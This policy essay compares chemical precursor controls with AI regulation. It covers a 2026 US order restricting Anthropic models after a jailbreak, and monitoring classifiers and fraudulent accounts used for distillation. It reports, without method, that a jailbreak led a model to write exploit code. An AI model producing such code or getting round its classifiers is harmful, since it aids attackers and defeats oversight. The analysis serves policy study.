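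Governments began by banning the fertiliser. Pakistan prohibited it in parts of its north-west in November 2009, and Afghanistan followed within months. IWPR's *Fertiliser Ban Hits Afghan Farmers* describes a farmer in Afghanistan's Kapisa province whose wheat harvest had dropped from 11 tons to four, and a merchant there whose exports of dried prunes had fallen by more than half. A lecturer at an agricultural institute in the neighbouring province thought the symptoms pointed to a lack of nitrogen. The head of Kapisa's agriculture department saw no effect from the ban and suggested that pests were the cause.

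Accounts from a few farmers in one province are not enough to establish how much the ban cost, but Dawn's *Fertiliser-ban in Fata may curb terrorism, but adds to farmers woes* reports similar complaints from Pakistan's tribal areas. A researcher at Pakistan's fertiliser development centre told The Christian Science Monitor that urea, the usual alternative, works poorly on unirrigated land. UNHCR's *Pakistan* describes some farmers turning to smugglers. Farmers in Northern Ireland had a usable substitute, and the government bought up their old stocks. The provincial official in Kapisa ruled out compensation, though a ministry spokesman in Kabul held out some hope of it.

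The United States meanwhile pressed the manufacturer, Fatima Group, to dye the white fertiliser so that border guards could tell it from goods such as soap powder, and to make the formula harder to turn into explosives. Fatima agreed to colour its bags. By December 2011 it had also stopped supplying dealers in one border province, its chairman said in The Express Tribune's *Fertiliser or bomb*. It later withdrew from a second. In December 2012 Barbero judged that nothing the industry or the government had done had much affected the flow into Afghanistan.

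Early in 2013, diplomats said that Fatima, a Pakistani firm, had invented a fertiliser that nobody could convert into bomb material, according to Dawn's *Pakistani firm makes IED proof fertiliser* (2013). By May, a company spokesman called it "much less explosive" and would not give details. AgWeb's *Indiana Governor Pence Folds Posey County Project* notes that outsiders had not yet tested it. In April 2014, US officials were still describing an experimental formula under development, The Washington Times (2014) reported.

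Fatima had a good reason to announce progress early. Indiana had suspended its support for $1.3 billion in tax-exempt bonds that would help pay for a Fatima plant there, and the state reopened talks because of the new formula.

That formula did not replace the ordinary product. In December 2023 officials in a district of north-west Pakistan were still banning sales of calcium ammonium nitrate, according to Dawn's *Sale of ammonium nitrate fertiliser banned in Swabi* (2023). An official told Dawn that smugglers brought it in from provinces that had no ban.

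An American attempt failed more quickly. In 2013 Sandia National Laboratories' *Fertilizer that fizzles in a homemade bomb could save lives* announced a fertiliser that fed crops at least as well as ammonium nitrate and could not detonate. Sandia, a US government laboratory, had no authority to test bombs, so a Pentagon team tested the fertiliser. The team set off one bomb made with ordinary fertiliser and one made with Sandia's at the same range. Both exploded, and the new formula reduced the blast pressure by about 5 per cent, according to the Portland Press Herald. One pair of explosions is too few to establish that percentage, but it disproved the claim that the fertiliser could not detonate. As with Porter's patent, the announcement came before a realistic test.

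The insurgents were also moving to a second chemical, which Pakistan imports legally for making textiles and matches. The figures that Barbero gave for 2012 and those in The Washington Times for 2013 allow a rough comparison:

| Main ingredient | Share of bombs, 2012 | Share of bombs, 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calcium ammonium nitrate | about 60% | about 38% |
| The second chemical | 23% | about 36% |

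The two sources count slightly different sets of bombs, so small differences between their figures mean little. Still, the second chemical's gain equals more than half of the fertiliser's loss. The controls may not have caused this substitution. Barbero said the insurgents considered the second chemical the better explosive, so they might have switched anyway, and Afghanistan had banned imports of both.

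### Cold tablets that resist conversion

Tablet makers had an easier task in one respect, because they could add ingredients that would be far too expensive in something farmers buy by the ton. Acura Pharmaceuticals launched Nexafed, a pseudoephedrine tablet, in the United States in late 2012, and a competitor, Zephrex-D, appeared at about the same time. Nexafed's inactive ingredients hinder attempts to extract or convert the drug.

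Acura paid for the published test of Nexafed. Two of the three authors were Acura employees and shareholders, and the third worked for one of its contractors. An independent laboratory compared tablets made with Nexafed's technology against Sudafed, the best-known ordinary brand. Its chemists first tried to recover pure pseudoephedrine, as large illegal laboratories do. They recovered most of it from the Sudafed and none from the resistant tablets.

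The chemists then copied the methods of small home laboratories. The resistant tablets still produced methamphetamine, but on average 44 per cent less than ordinary Sudafed. The laboratory ran only four trials of each product, but the highest yield from the resistant tablets was below the lowest from Sudafed.

In a separate trial, 30 healthy adults took the two medicines at least a week apart. Drug levels in their blood were close enough to meet the Food and Drug Administration's standard for equivalent products.

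The evidence that Nexafed works as a medicine is better than the evidence that it resists misuse. The trial with volunteers followed a standard design, had a fixed threshold to meet, and used tablets from a full commercial batch. The misuse tests were few and used tablets made on small-scale development equipment. A clumsy home producer might get even less from the tablets than the professional chemists did, but one with months to practise might get more.

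Taking the 44 per cent at face value, a producer would need this many times as many tablets for the same output:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.8

A group that had relied on ten buyers would need eighteen. Each extra buyer costs money and may talk to the police, but the brokers who supplied illegal laboratories had been recruiting that many people for years.

US pharmacies had to sell Nexafed under the same federal rules as Sudafed. The law lets regulators exempt a pseudoephedrine product only if it cannot be used to make methamphetamine, and Nexafed still gives more than half the usual yield. According to the published test, states that required a prescription for pseudoephedrine had provisions for exempting resistant tablets. That would have given patients there a reason to choose them, but only while the prescription rules lasted.

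Resistant tablets remained a niche product. They gave patients the same relief as ordinary tablets and required the same checks, so patients had little reason to switch. Anyone buying for an illegal laboratory could ask for the ordinary brand. According to the published test, resistant tablets would have little effect on illegal production while pharmacies sold both kinds. A legislature could have removed ordinary tablets from sale, but none made resistant tablets compulsory nationwide. Researchers also have little evidence of the tablets' effect on illegal laboratories, since the 2025 review by Giommoni and colleagues covers only earlier controls.

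### Whether the harmful property can be separated from the useful one

The nitrate in ammonium nitrate fertiliser feeds the crop, but it also supplies the oxygen for an explosion. Removing it means making a different fertiliser, such as urea, which may not suit the land. If manufacturers instead keep the nitrate and add other materials around it, a patient person can try to undo the change.

Pseudoephedrine poses the same difficulty because the molecule that relieves congestion is also the raw material for methamphetamine. Phenylephrine, the substitute sold on open shelves, is useless to methamphetamine producers, but it doesn't relieve congestion either. Nexafed kept pseudoephedrine and changed the rest of the tablet. This approach is more promising because patients only have to swallow the tablet, while producers have to extract the pseudoephedrine or convert it. The more an offender's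 use of a product differs from a customer's, the easier it is for an engineer to obstruct one without affecting the other.

A reformulation is a barrier if a determined person with time, money and some skill still cannot undo it, and a delay if they can undo it with more work or more material. Phenylephrine is a barrier, but it does not work as a medicine. Northern Ireland's diluted fertiliser and Nexafed are delays. The same distinction applies to the lasting limits that developers try to train into published AI weights.

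Officials who believe a reformulated product prevents misuse, when it only delays it, may drop the checks that were preventing most of the misuse. US law guards against this by exempting a cold tablet only if it is impossible to convert. But this standard gives manufacturers little reward for making a tablet that is only harder to convert, even though such a tablet may still be worth having.

### The case for a delay

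Some offenders lack determination or skill. Faisal Shahzad's attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010 failed because he had bought a fertiliser that does not explode, Mother Jones reports. He made this mistake despite some training from the Pakistani Taliban. A spokeswoman for the Fertilizer Institute, the industry's trade body, argued that the effort needed to convert a safer fertiliser is a layer of protection.

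Extra work also takes time, and people may notice something while it goes on. Suppose that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of being caught in each week of preparation, and that a reformulated product lengthens the preparation from two weeks to eight. The chance of being caught at some point rises from about 10 per cent to about 34 per cent:

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Suppose also that half of all would-be attackers lack the skill to reverse the change and give up. Of every ten who start, about nine would have succeeded with the old product and about three would with the new one. These figures are invented to show how a change that any expert can undo might still prevent most attacks.

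The calculation assumes that each attacker has to learn the skill separately. In Afghanistan, one competent workshop could process fertiliser for many bombs, and the people who planted them didn't need to know any chemistry. Methamphetamine producers mostly learn from relatives or friends. A delay therefore hinders people working alone the most and organised groups the least, because a group can spread the effort of learning over many attacks or batches.

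Even a person working alone may have enough patience to get around a reformulated product. The Oslo bomb contained calcium ammonium nitrate, a diluted fertiliser, as well as undiluted ammonium nitrate, according to Barbero (2012) in a paper for the fertiliser industry. The bomber spent weeks in the spring of 2011 preparing it on a rented farm, while a customs tip about him went unchecked.

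## Replacement chemicals and the move to regulate them as families

Offenders who cannot get a chemical, or cannot undo a change to it, may switch to another one. The Mexican producers who took over much of the American methamphetamine market switched when they lost access to pseudoephedrine. If a law names the chemicals it controls, a replacement stays legal until officials add it to the list. Adding it can take a year in the European Union (EU), and a chemist may find the next replacement sooner.

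Governments still rely on lists because lists are easy to apply. A trader can look up a name, and a prosecutor doesn't have to argue about what the law covers. Lists work well when only a few chemicals will serve the purpose, but badly when a producer can choose among many closely related ones.

### The 1988 UN convention and the EU's categories

The main international list is in the United Nations (UN) convention against drug trafficking, adopted in Vienna in 1988. Article 12 requires governments to stop drug makers from diverting chemicals out of lawful trade, and two tables list the chemicals covered. The rules are stricter for Table I. For example, a government can ask for advance notice of any Table I shipment to its territory, which gives it time to check the buyer.

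To add a chemical to the controlled list, a government or the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of independent experts, first submits evidence. The board assesses how often drug makers use the chemical and how important its lawful uses are. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member governments, then decides by a two-thirds majority. The controls bind everyone 180 days after the UN announces the decision.

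The convention requires evidence that drug makers already use a chemical before it can be listed, so the list always lagged behind the trade. In March 2024 every member of the UN commission voted to add several close relatives of controlled precursors, even though they did not meet this test. Most of them had never been detected, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025).

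The EU applies the convention through two regulations, one for trade inside the Union and one for imports and exports, which sort precursors into four categories. Category 1 covers chemicals that form the core of the drug molecule, Category 2 covers less sensitive substances, and Category 3 covers bulk chemicals with widespread ordinary uses. Category 4, which applies only to external trade, covers medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Depending on the category, a company may need a licence or a registration, and may have to secure its premises, report suspicious orders and keep records for three years. About 4,000 companies held a licence or registration in 2023, and European industry lawfully uses about 10.6 million tonnes of these chemicals a year.

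### From one unlisted relative to the next

Designer precursors appeared in Europe around 2010 in response to controls on traditional ones. One example involves BMK, an amphetamine precursor that perfumers and food companies also use, which has been in the EU's Category 1 since the 1990s. Producers switched to a related chemical, APAAN, and seizures of it fell sharply after the EU listed it in late 2013. In 2018 another relative, APAA, replaced it. Producers expected the EU to list APAA too, and switched to a third, MAPA, before it did. Seizures fell again after the EU listed both APAA and MAPA in 2020, but it had to add more relatives in 2022 and 2023.

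Listing therefore seems to drive a chemical out of the trade, but it doesn't necessarily reduce amphetamine production. Listing also works poorly if other countries don't do the same. Two more relatives of BMK that the EU listed in 2020 remained easy to get, which the European Commission attributes to the lack of an international control at the time.

In 2023 European authorities seized about 131 tonnes of designer precursors and 14 tonnes of the traditional key precursors. Yearly seizures of designer precursors vary widely, from 53 tonnes in 2013 to 7 in 2015, 70 in 2018 and 17 in 2021. A few large shipments or a busy customs office could account for such jumps, so the eightfold rise in seizures from 2021 to 2023 is weak evidence that the trade grew as much. The share is more informative, since designer precursors outweighed traditional ones in every year from 2012 to 2023 except 2015.

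Most of the precursor supply probably gets through. Authorities seized about 48 tonnes of key precursors for amphetamines and ecstasy in 2022, while the Commission estimates that producers needed 198 to 379 tonnes to supply European users that year. If the seized chemicals came on top of that amount, the authorities caught 11 to 20 per cent of the total. The true share is likely lower, because European laboratories also export.

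### How long a listing takes

To list a chemical, the European Commission must consult the public and notify trading partners, and the Parliament and national governments then have two months to object. In April 2026, for example, the EU published Delegated Regulation 2026/314, which controls nine more precursors. Eight are used to make four synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and the ninth is used to make amphetamine, according to the EU's drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). The agency had assessed the chemicals in 2025. The controls applied at least eight months later, from 18 September 2026, after industry had four months to adapt.

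Lists of finished drugs have the same problem. On 7 December 2026 the Commission decided to ban two synthetic opioids that member states had linked to more than 30 deaths in two years. Authorities had seized one of them 228 times since 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans synthetic opioids tied to 30 deaths over two years* (2026). Once the measure enters into force, member states will have six months to criminalize trafficking in the two drugs.

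### Fentanyl and bans on whole classes

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a small parcel can supply many users. The UN commission put fentanyl's two main precursors under control in 2017. Producers switched to other precursors, and the commission added three of those to the controls in 2022.

In February 2018 the United States temporarily banned variants of fentanyl itself as a class, defined by the ways a molecule may differ from fentanyl. China did something similar in 2019. The European Commission cites US Justice Department testimony that the US ban greatly slowed the arrival of new variants.

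This is encouraging, but the department enforces the ban and wanted to keep it. Fewer new variants also doesn't necessarily mean less fentanyl. American deaths involving synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2021, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl itself, which the law had controlled by name for decades. Scientists objected that the class included substances nobody had tested, some of which might be harmless or medically useful. Congress extended the temporary ban several times before making it permanent in July 2025 and simplifying registration for researchers.

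The Commission lists the United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China among the countries that have since applied the idea to precursors by controlling families or derivatives. China issued further restrictions on precursors in September 2026, just before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Noovo Info's *Nouvelles restrictions chinoises sur les précurseurs chimiques avant le sommet Trump-Xi* (2026) reports that they took effect immediately. Slow listing is therefore partly a choice, though skipping consultation gives honest companies no time to prepare.

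### What the EU found wrong with its older rules

The Commission's 2020 evaluation found that the rules did not deal adequately with designer precursors and that countries enforced them unevenly. In theory, a catch-all clause already let EU member states act against suspicious transactions in any substance that could serve as a precursor, even an unlisted one.

The clause failed for three reasons. Countries could adopt such powers but did not have to, and only a few did. Officials struggled to find enough evidence to justify stepping in when the chemical itself was legal. At the external border, they could stop a shipment but not seize it, so a smuggler could keep the goods and try again.

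Sellers did not supply much of the missing evidence. In a survey covering 2023, 16 member states had received a total of 324 reports of suspicious transactions. Three countries accounted for about two-thirds of the reports, and seven others reported none. In the same year, authorities made about 1,900 seizures of traditional precursors diverted from lawful trade. One report may concern several shipments, so the two figures don't give a detection rate, but sellers evidently missed or ignored many suspicious transactions. Some may not have known what to look for, because national authorities share the EU's voluntary watch list of unlisted chemicals only with companies they trust.

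Lawful businesses did most of the paperwork, although designer precursors rarely pass through lawful trade. Companies spent an estimated €22.5 million a year on customer declarations, which are signed statements of how a buyer will use a chemical and are easy to falsify. In one survey of 81 companies, 29 called the burden unnecessary and 29 called it acceptable.

The burden of controls also tends to outlast the benefit, because officials keep adding chemicals to the list and traders must still check for the old ones after drug makers have switched to others. The Commission cites the economists Benjamin Blemings and Scott Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that methamphetamine precursor controls brought temporary gains and permanent costs.

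### The reform of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing both regulations with one (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). The proposal aimed to reduce paperwork and make the rules easier to adapt to changes in the drug market (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026).

The impact assessment compared two ways of listing a family of chemicals. Both name a base molecule and the changes to it that the law also covers. The narrower version includes a limited number of precise changes and would cover roughly 100 to 200 substances. Anyone with a lawful use would notify the authorities beforehand. The wider version includes more changes, would cover 300 to 400 substances and would require a special licence.

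The European Commission estimated that reform could make 60 per cent fewer precursors available to drug makers. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of such assessments, asked how it had reached that figure. The board also thought it unclear how far the measures would reduce crime and harm to health, or how they would affect innovation. In reply, the Commission explained its method and gave more prominence to the estimate's limitations. It also expected similar effects from the narrower and wider families, although the wider one covers at least 50 per cent more substances. The 60 per cent figure is best read as a guess that availability would fall.

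Checking a list has a more predictable cost. The Commission expects to add about 30 more designer precursors under the present system. It assumes that each of some 1,200 licensed companies spends an hour and a half checking whether it handles a newly listed substance, at €35.65 an hour:

1.5 × €35.65 × 1,200 × 30 ≈ €1.9 million

At the same rate, checking a family of 200 substances would cost about €12.8 million. The current system would cost as much if it eventually listed the same 200 substances one by one, so regulating them as a family mostly brings the expense forward.

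In November 2026 two committees of the European Parliament backed an amended version by 85 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026), online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live, suspend rule-breaking sellers or remove their listings, and report unauthorised sellers. This goes further than the EU's explosives law, which does not make marketplaces check licences themselves. The committees also wanted companies to report suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors, which would make part of the old catch-all a duty.

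For urgent cases, the committees proposed letting a member state temporarily restrict a new substance that seriously threatens public health or safety. The Commission would have three months to assess whether the whole Union needed a measure.

By 13 November the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, were negotiating the final text, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*. On 7 December they reached a deal that includes a ban on designer precursors, as 24 ore's *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’* (2026) reports. Both institutions still have to adopt it formally.

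### Four ways to write the rule

| | Speed | Legal certainty | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Up to a year or more per chemical in the EU | High, since anyone can look up the name | Limited to listed chemicals, but a Category 1 licence applies even to small samples |
| Chemical family | Covers future relatives from the first day | High if the law defines the structure exactly, low if it says only "similar" | Wider, since it includes substances nobody has studied |
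| Catch-all duty | Immediate, once someone is suspicious | Low, since it depends on what a seller knew or should have suspected | Light on paper, but sellers may refuse unusual orders |
| Fast-track listing | Weeks, if officials act promptly | High while it lasts, but rules may differ between countries | As for a named list, with less warning |

The entry on "similar" chemicals draws on a US law of 1986, which treats a drug as illegal if it is "substantially similar" to a banned one and meant for human consumption. Courts have had to hear opposing chemists argue about what "substantially similar" means. Defining a family by a diagram and a set of permitted changes avoids most of these disputes, because a competent chemist can tell beforehand whether a substance belongs.

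For designer precursors, controlling a precisely defined chemical family looks like the best of the four options, with a simple notification procedure for researchers. A catch-all duty works better for common chemicals that the law cannot sensibly restrict, if sellers know what to watch for and officials may seize the goods. Fast-track listing is useful for a chemical outside every family, but it does not prevent a switch to another unlisted chemical.

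Researchers have some reason to worry about regulating chemicals as families. Of 36 surveyed companies that work with Category 1 precursors, 10 do research and development. Six companies said the growth of the illegal trade had already made research on new chemicals harder or more expensive, because they could not easily get certain substances.

### Why designer precursors are easier to ban

Banning a chemical with no ordinary use hurts hardly anyone. In Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the value of ordinary use is then close to zero, so the harm from misuse far outweighs it and even a clumsy ban is justified. Acetic anhydride, however, is used to make plastics and medicines as well as heroin, and a ban would hurt the makers of plastics and medicines far more than it would hurt the traffickers.

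Misuse of designer precursors is also easier to recognise. A customs officer who finds a drum of one with no research notification already has a reason to seize it, whereas with a drum of acetic anhydride the officer has to find out who ordered it and why.

A family ban makes a substance illegal before anyone has seen it, but officers still have to identify what is in a drum. Portable scanners compare a sample with a library of known substances, which may not include a new one. Officers can't rely on the ban at a border until laboratories can identify the new substance. Eleven of 37 national authorities told the Commission's consultants that they lacked the capacity to enforce the rules properly.

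The Commission accepts that industry could one day find a lawful purpose for some of these chemicals, so it wants to keep a route open for legitimate users.

### What an AI rule would list

A law on AI models also needs a trigger, the fact about a model that brings it under the law. The trigger could be the model's name, the amount of computing used to train it, or a measured ability.

Naming a model gives the most certainty, and a government can do it quickly. But a named model can have many variants, such as the versions without guardrails that Özcan and colleagues counted. A legislature could copy the way chemicals are regulated as families and cover every model made by changing the listed model's weights. That would catch fine-tuned versions if investigators could prove where they came from. It would miss a new model trained on the listed model's answers, because the two share no weights.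 It would also miss a rival's model of equal ability, including a foreign one.

A computing threshold covers models that do not exist yet, and a developer can tell in advance whether a training run will cross it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that pace holds, the computing needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is, after t years:

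10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold every year, matching one trained with 10²⁶ floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and less than the threshold after some 15 months. An equally able model would then escape the presumption of systemic risk. Regulators could keep pace by cutting the threshold sixfold every year, but each cut would also bring in weaker models from less efficient developers.

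A capability trigger applies to what a model can do, however little computing went into it. For instance, a law might cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Greater efficiency would not exempt such a model, but it would let many more people afford one. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if using a dangerous ability costs $10,000 a month today, it would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. A rule written for a few large companies would by then have to cover small firms, universities and individuals, most of them with harmless purposes.

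Capability triggers also give less legal certainty. Nobody can measure an ability until there is a model to test, two laboratories may get different results, and later fine-tuning can add abilities that the first test did not find. The likely remedy is for regulators to use a computing threshold to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what further duties they have. The AI Act went part of the way by also letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, much as a catch-all clause covers an unlisted chemical.

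None of these triggers makes a general-purpose model as easy to ban as a designer precursor. The closest equivalent to a designer precursor would be a model fine-tuned solely to help with weapons or attacks. Such a model has almost no ordinary users outside safety research, so a legislature could ban it with little harm to anyone else. But the general-purpose model it came from is more like acetic anhydride, because a ban would mostly burden its many lawful users.

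## The 2026 US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: identity checks for hosted models

A government can try to control who uses a general-purpose model instead of banning it, much as European governments do with strong hydrogen peroxide. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department tried this by telling Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two models that the company hosts on its own servers. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut out everyone, and the public version stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

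This case is the closest so far to a full-scale trial of point-of-sale controls on AI. But its failure is weak evidence against better checks, because the department required a check that the seller could not carry out and gave it no time to prepare.

### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these safeguards also covered questions about sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

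At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

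The order exempted US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would have had to sort its users by immigration status in one evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Their foreign employees could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

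The department lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

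None of these conditions involves nationality. The government had demanded a check of buyers' identities, but it settled for having the supplier monitor its customers and report suspicious ones.

### What the government feared

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter. The concern came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

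David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. But Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

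Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones of its own, could produce the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could still get the code from another model after Fable 5 was shut off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he credited such assessments to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the original and the revised safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two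 Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

Nationality was a poor way to find the people who might misuse a jailbreak. The shutdown stopped all use of the models, good and bad, so in Anderljung and Hazell's formula its Targetedness Ratio was 1. It was worthwhile only if misuse threatened more harm than all the ordinary use was worth. A perfect nationality check might not have done much better. Suppose that foreigners made up 90 per cent of the people who would misuse the models and 60 per cent of honest users:

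Targetedness Ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

The earlier hypothetical check for bomb makers had a ratio of 10. Nationality is more relevant to espionage, the subject of the regulation behind the order, but a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or set up an American company.

Anthropic's own remedy was narrower. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that inspects requests and answers. The classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that Amazon found, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

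The company is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have debated the jailbreak's severity as well as each other's motives.

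### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require an individual company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department can do this by private letter and without public consultation. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed this order. The order applied to every foreign person, although the regulation concerns only some countries.

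A more basic problem is that it was not obvious that anything had left the United States. When a user in Toronto typed a question, the weights stayed on the servers and the user received text.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange doesn't "release" the model under the regulations. A release has to reveal the technology, and in 2016 the department explained that merely potential access does not count. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country similarly leaves out compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the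 department already had that power.

The government has a better argument about the text a model returns. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled goods, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of models from four leading US developers. Without a jailbreak, each model produced information that probably fell under military export controls in at least one category, though the testers did not build anything to check its accuracy. On this reading, a provider exports controlled information whenever it gives such an answer to a foreigner.

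That reading is plausible, but it justifies controls only on particular answers. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including for the user in Toronto who wants help with a lease. His department could also argue that a foreign laboratory can get something close to a hosted model by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing because the possibility of laborious extraction is not a release, which is also why compiled software is exempt.

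Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department lifted the requirement a week later, which removed most of the urgency. (Export law also has an exemption for published material, which matters much more for open weights.)

In November the department found a way to control remote use without settling the question, by requiring licences for the chips, which are goods like any other. Under a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule adds up the computing in linked data centres, much as the electronic pharmacy logs add up purchases. It also deletes the entry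 for model weights from the export-control list.

### What a hosted provider can do after the sale

A shop loses control of a bottle of hydrogen peroxide when the customer leaves with it, but the provider of a hosted model can refuse the customer's next request. Somebody who needs help over several weeks has to keep coming back, and each request may reveal what the help is for. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, whereas no fertiliser company could recover everything it had sold in that time.

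Repeated requests give the provider many chances to notice misuse. Suppose that a harmful project needs 100 requests, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of leading the provider to close the account. The chance of finishing with the account still open is small:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

But this matters only if closing the account ends the project. If anyone can open a new account with another email address, the user loses an account about every 50 requests and carries on. The main use of an identity check is to keep banned users from opening new accounts; it cannot reveal a person's intentions.

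False and resold accounts weaken that benefit. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had sent Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly using services that resell access. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, so a provider checking one account at a time might notice little unusual. The groups that bought cold tablets at many pharmacies relied on the same weakness. A model provider is better placed than a pharmacist to spot such a pattern, because it holds all the records itself and can compare them from the start.

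Business customers create another gap. The provider may know that a hospital or a software firm holds the account without knowing which employee is using it. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to evaluate whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. An employer that followed this advice would have to ask its staff for documents that many have never had to show to use office software.

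People cannot read hundreds of millions of conversations, so classifiers have to make the first check. Because misuse is rare, most of the users they flag are innocent, as are most buyers named in reports of suspicious chemical sales. Anthropic deliberately increased the number of false flags for Fable 5 by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. To limit the disruption, it tells the user about the block and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, which gives the honest programmer a weaker answer, much as the hunter had to use a weaker bleach.

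### Verified access, step by step

A provider cannot judge some requests from their wording alone. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal who wants to hold the hospital's patient records to ransom may both ask a model to look for flaws in the software that manages those records. If the provider sees only the wording, it has to help both people or refuse both.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes deciding such cases by who is asking. The system would recognise when an answer falls in a dual-use area and give it only to users the provider has verified. Honest specialists would meet fewer refusals, and anonymous users would get less help with harmful requests that look innocent. The design is high-level and untested, and it depends on reliable verification.

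Verified access for the hospital engineer might begin with an ordinary account that requires only an email address and a payment card. This account provides the general model with all its safeguards, which is all that most people need. Omitting identity checks from this basic tier protects the privacy of people who never request further access.

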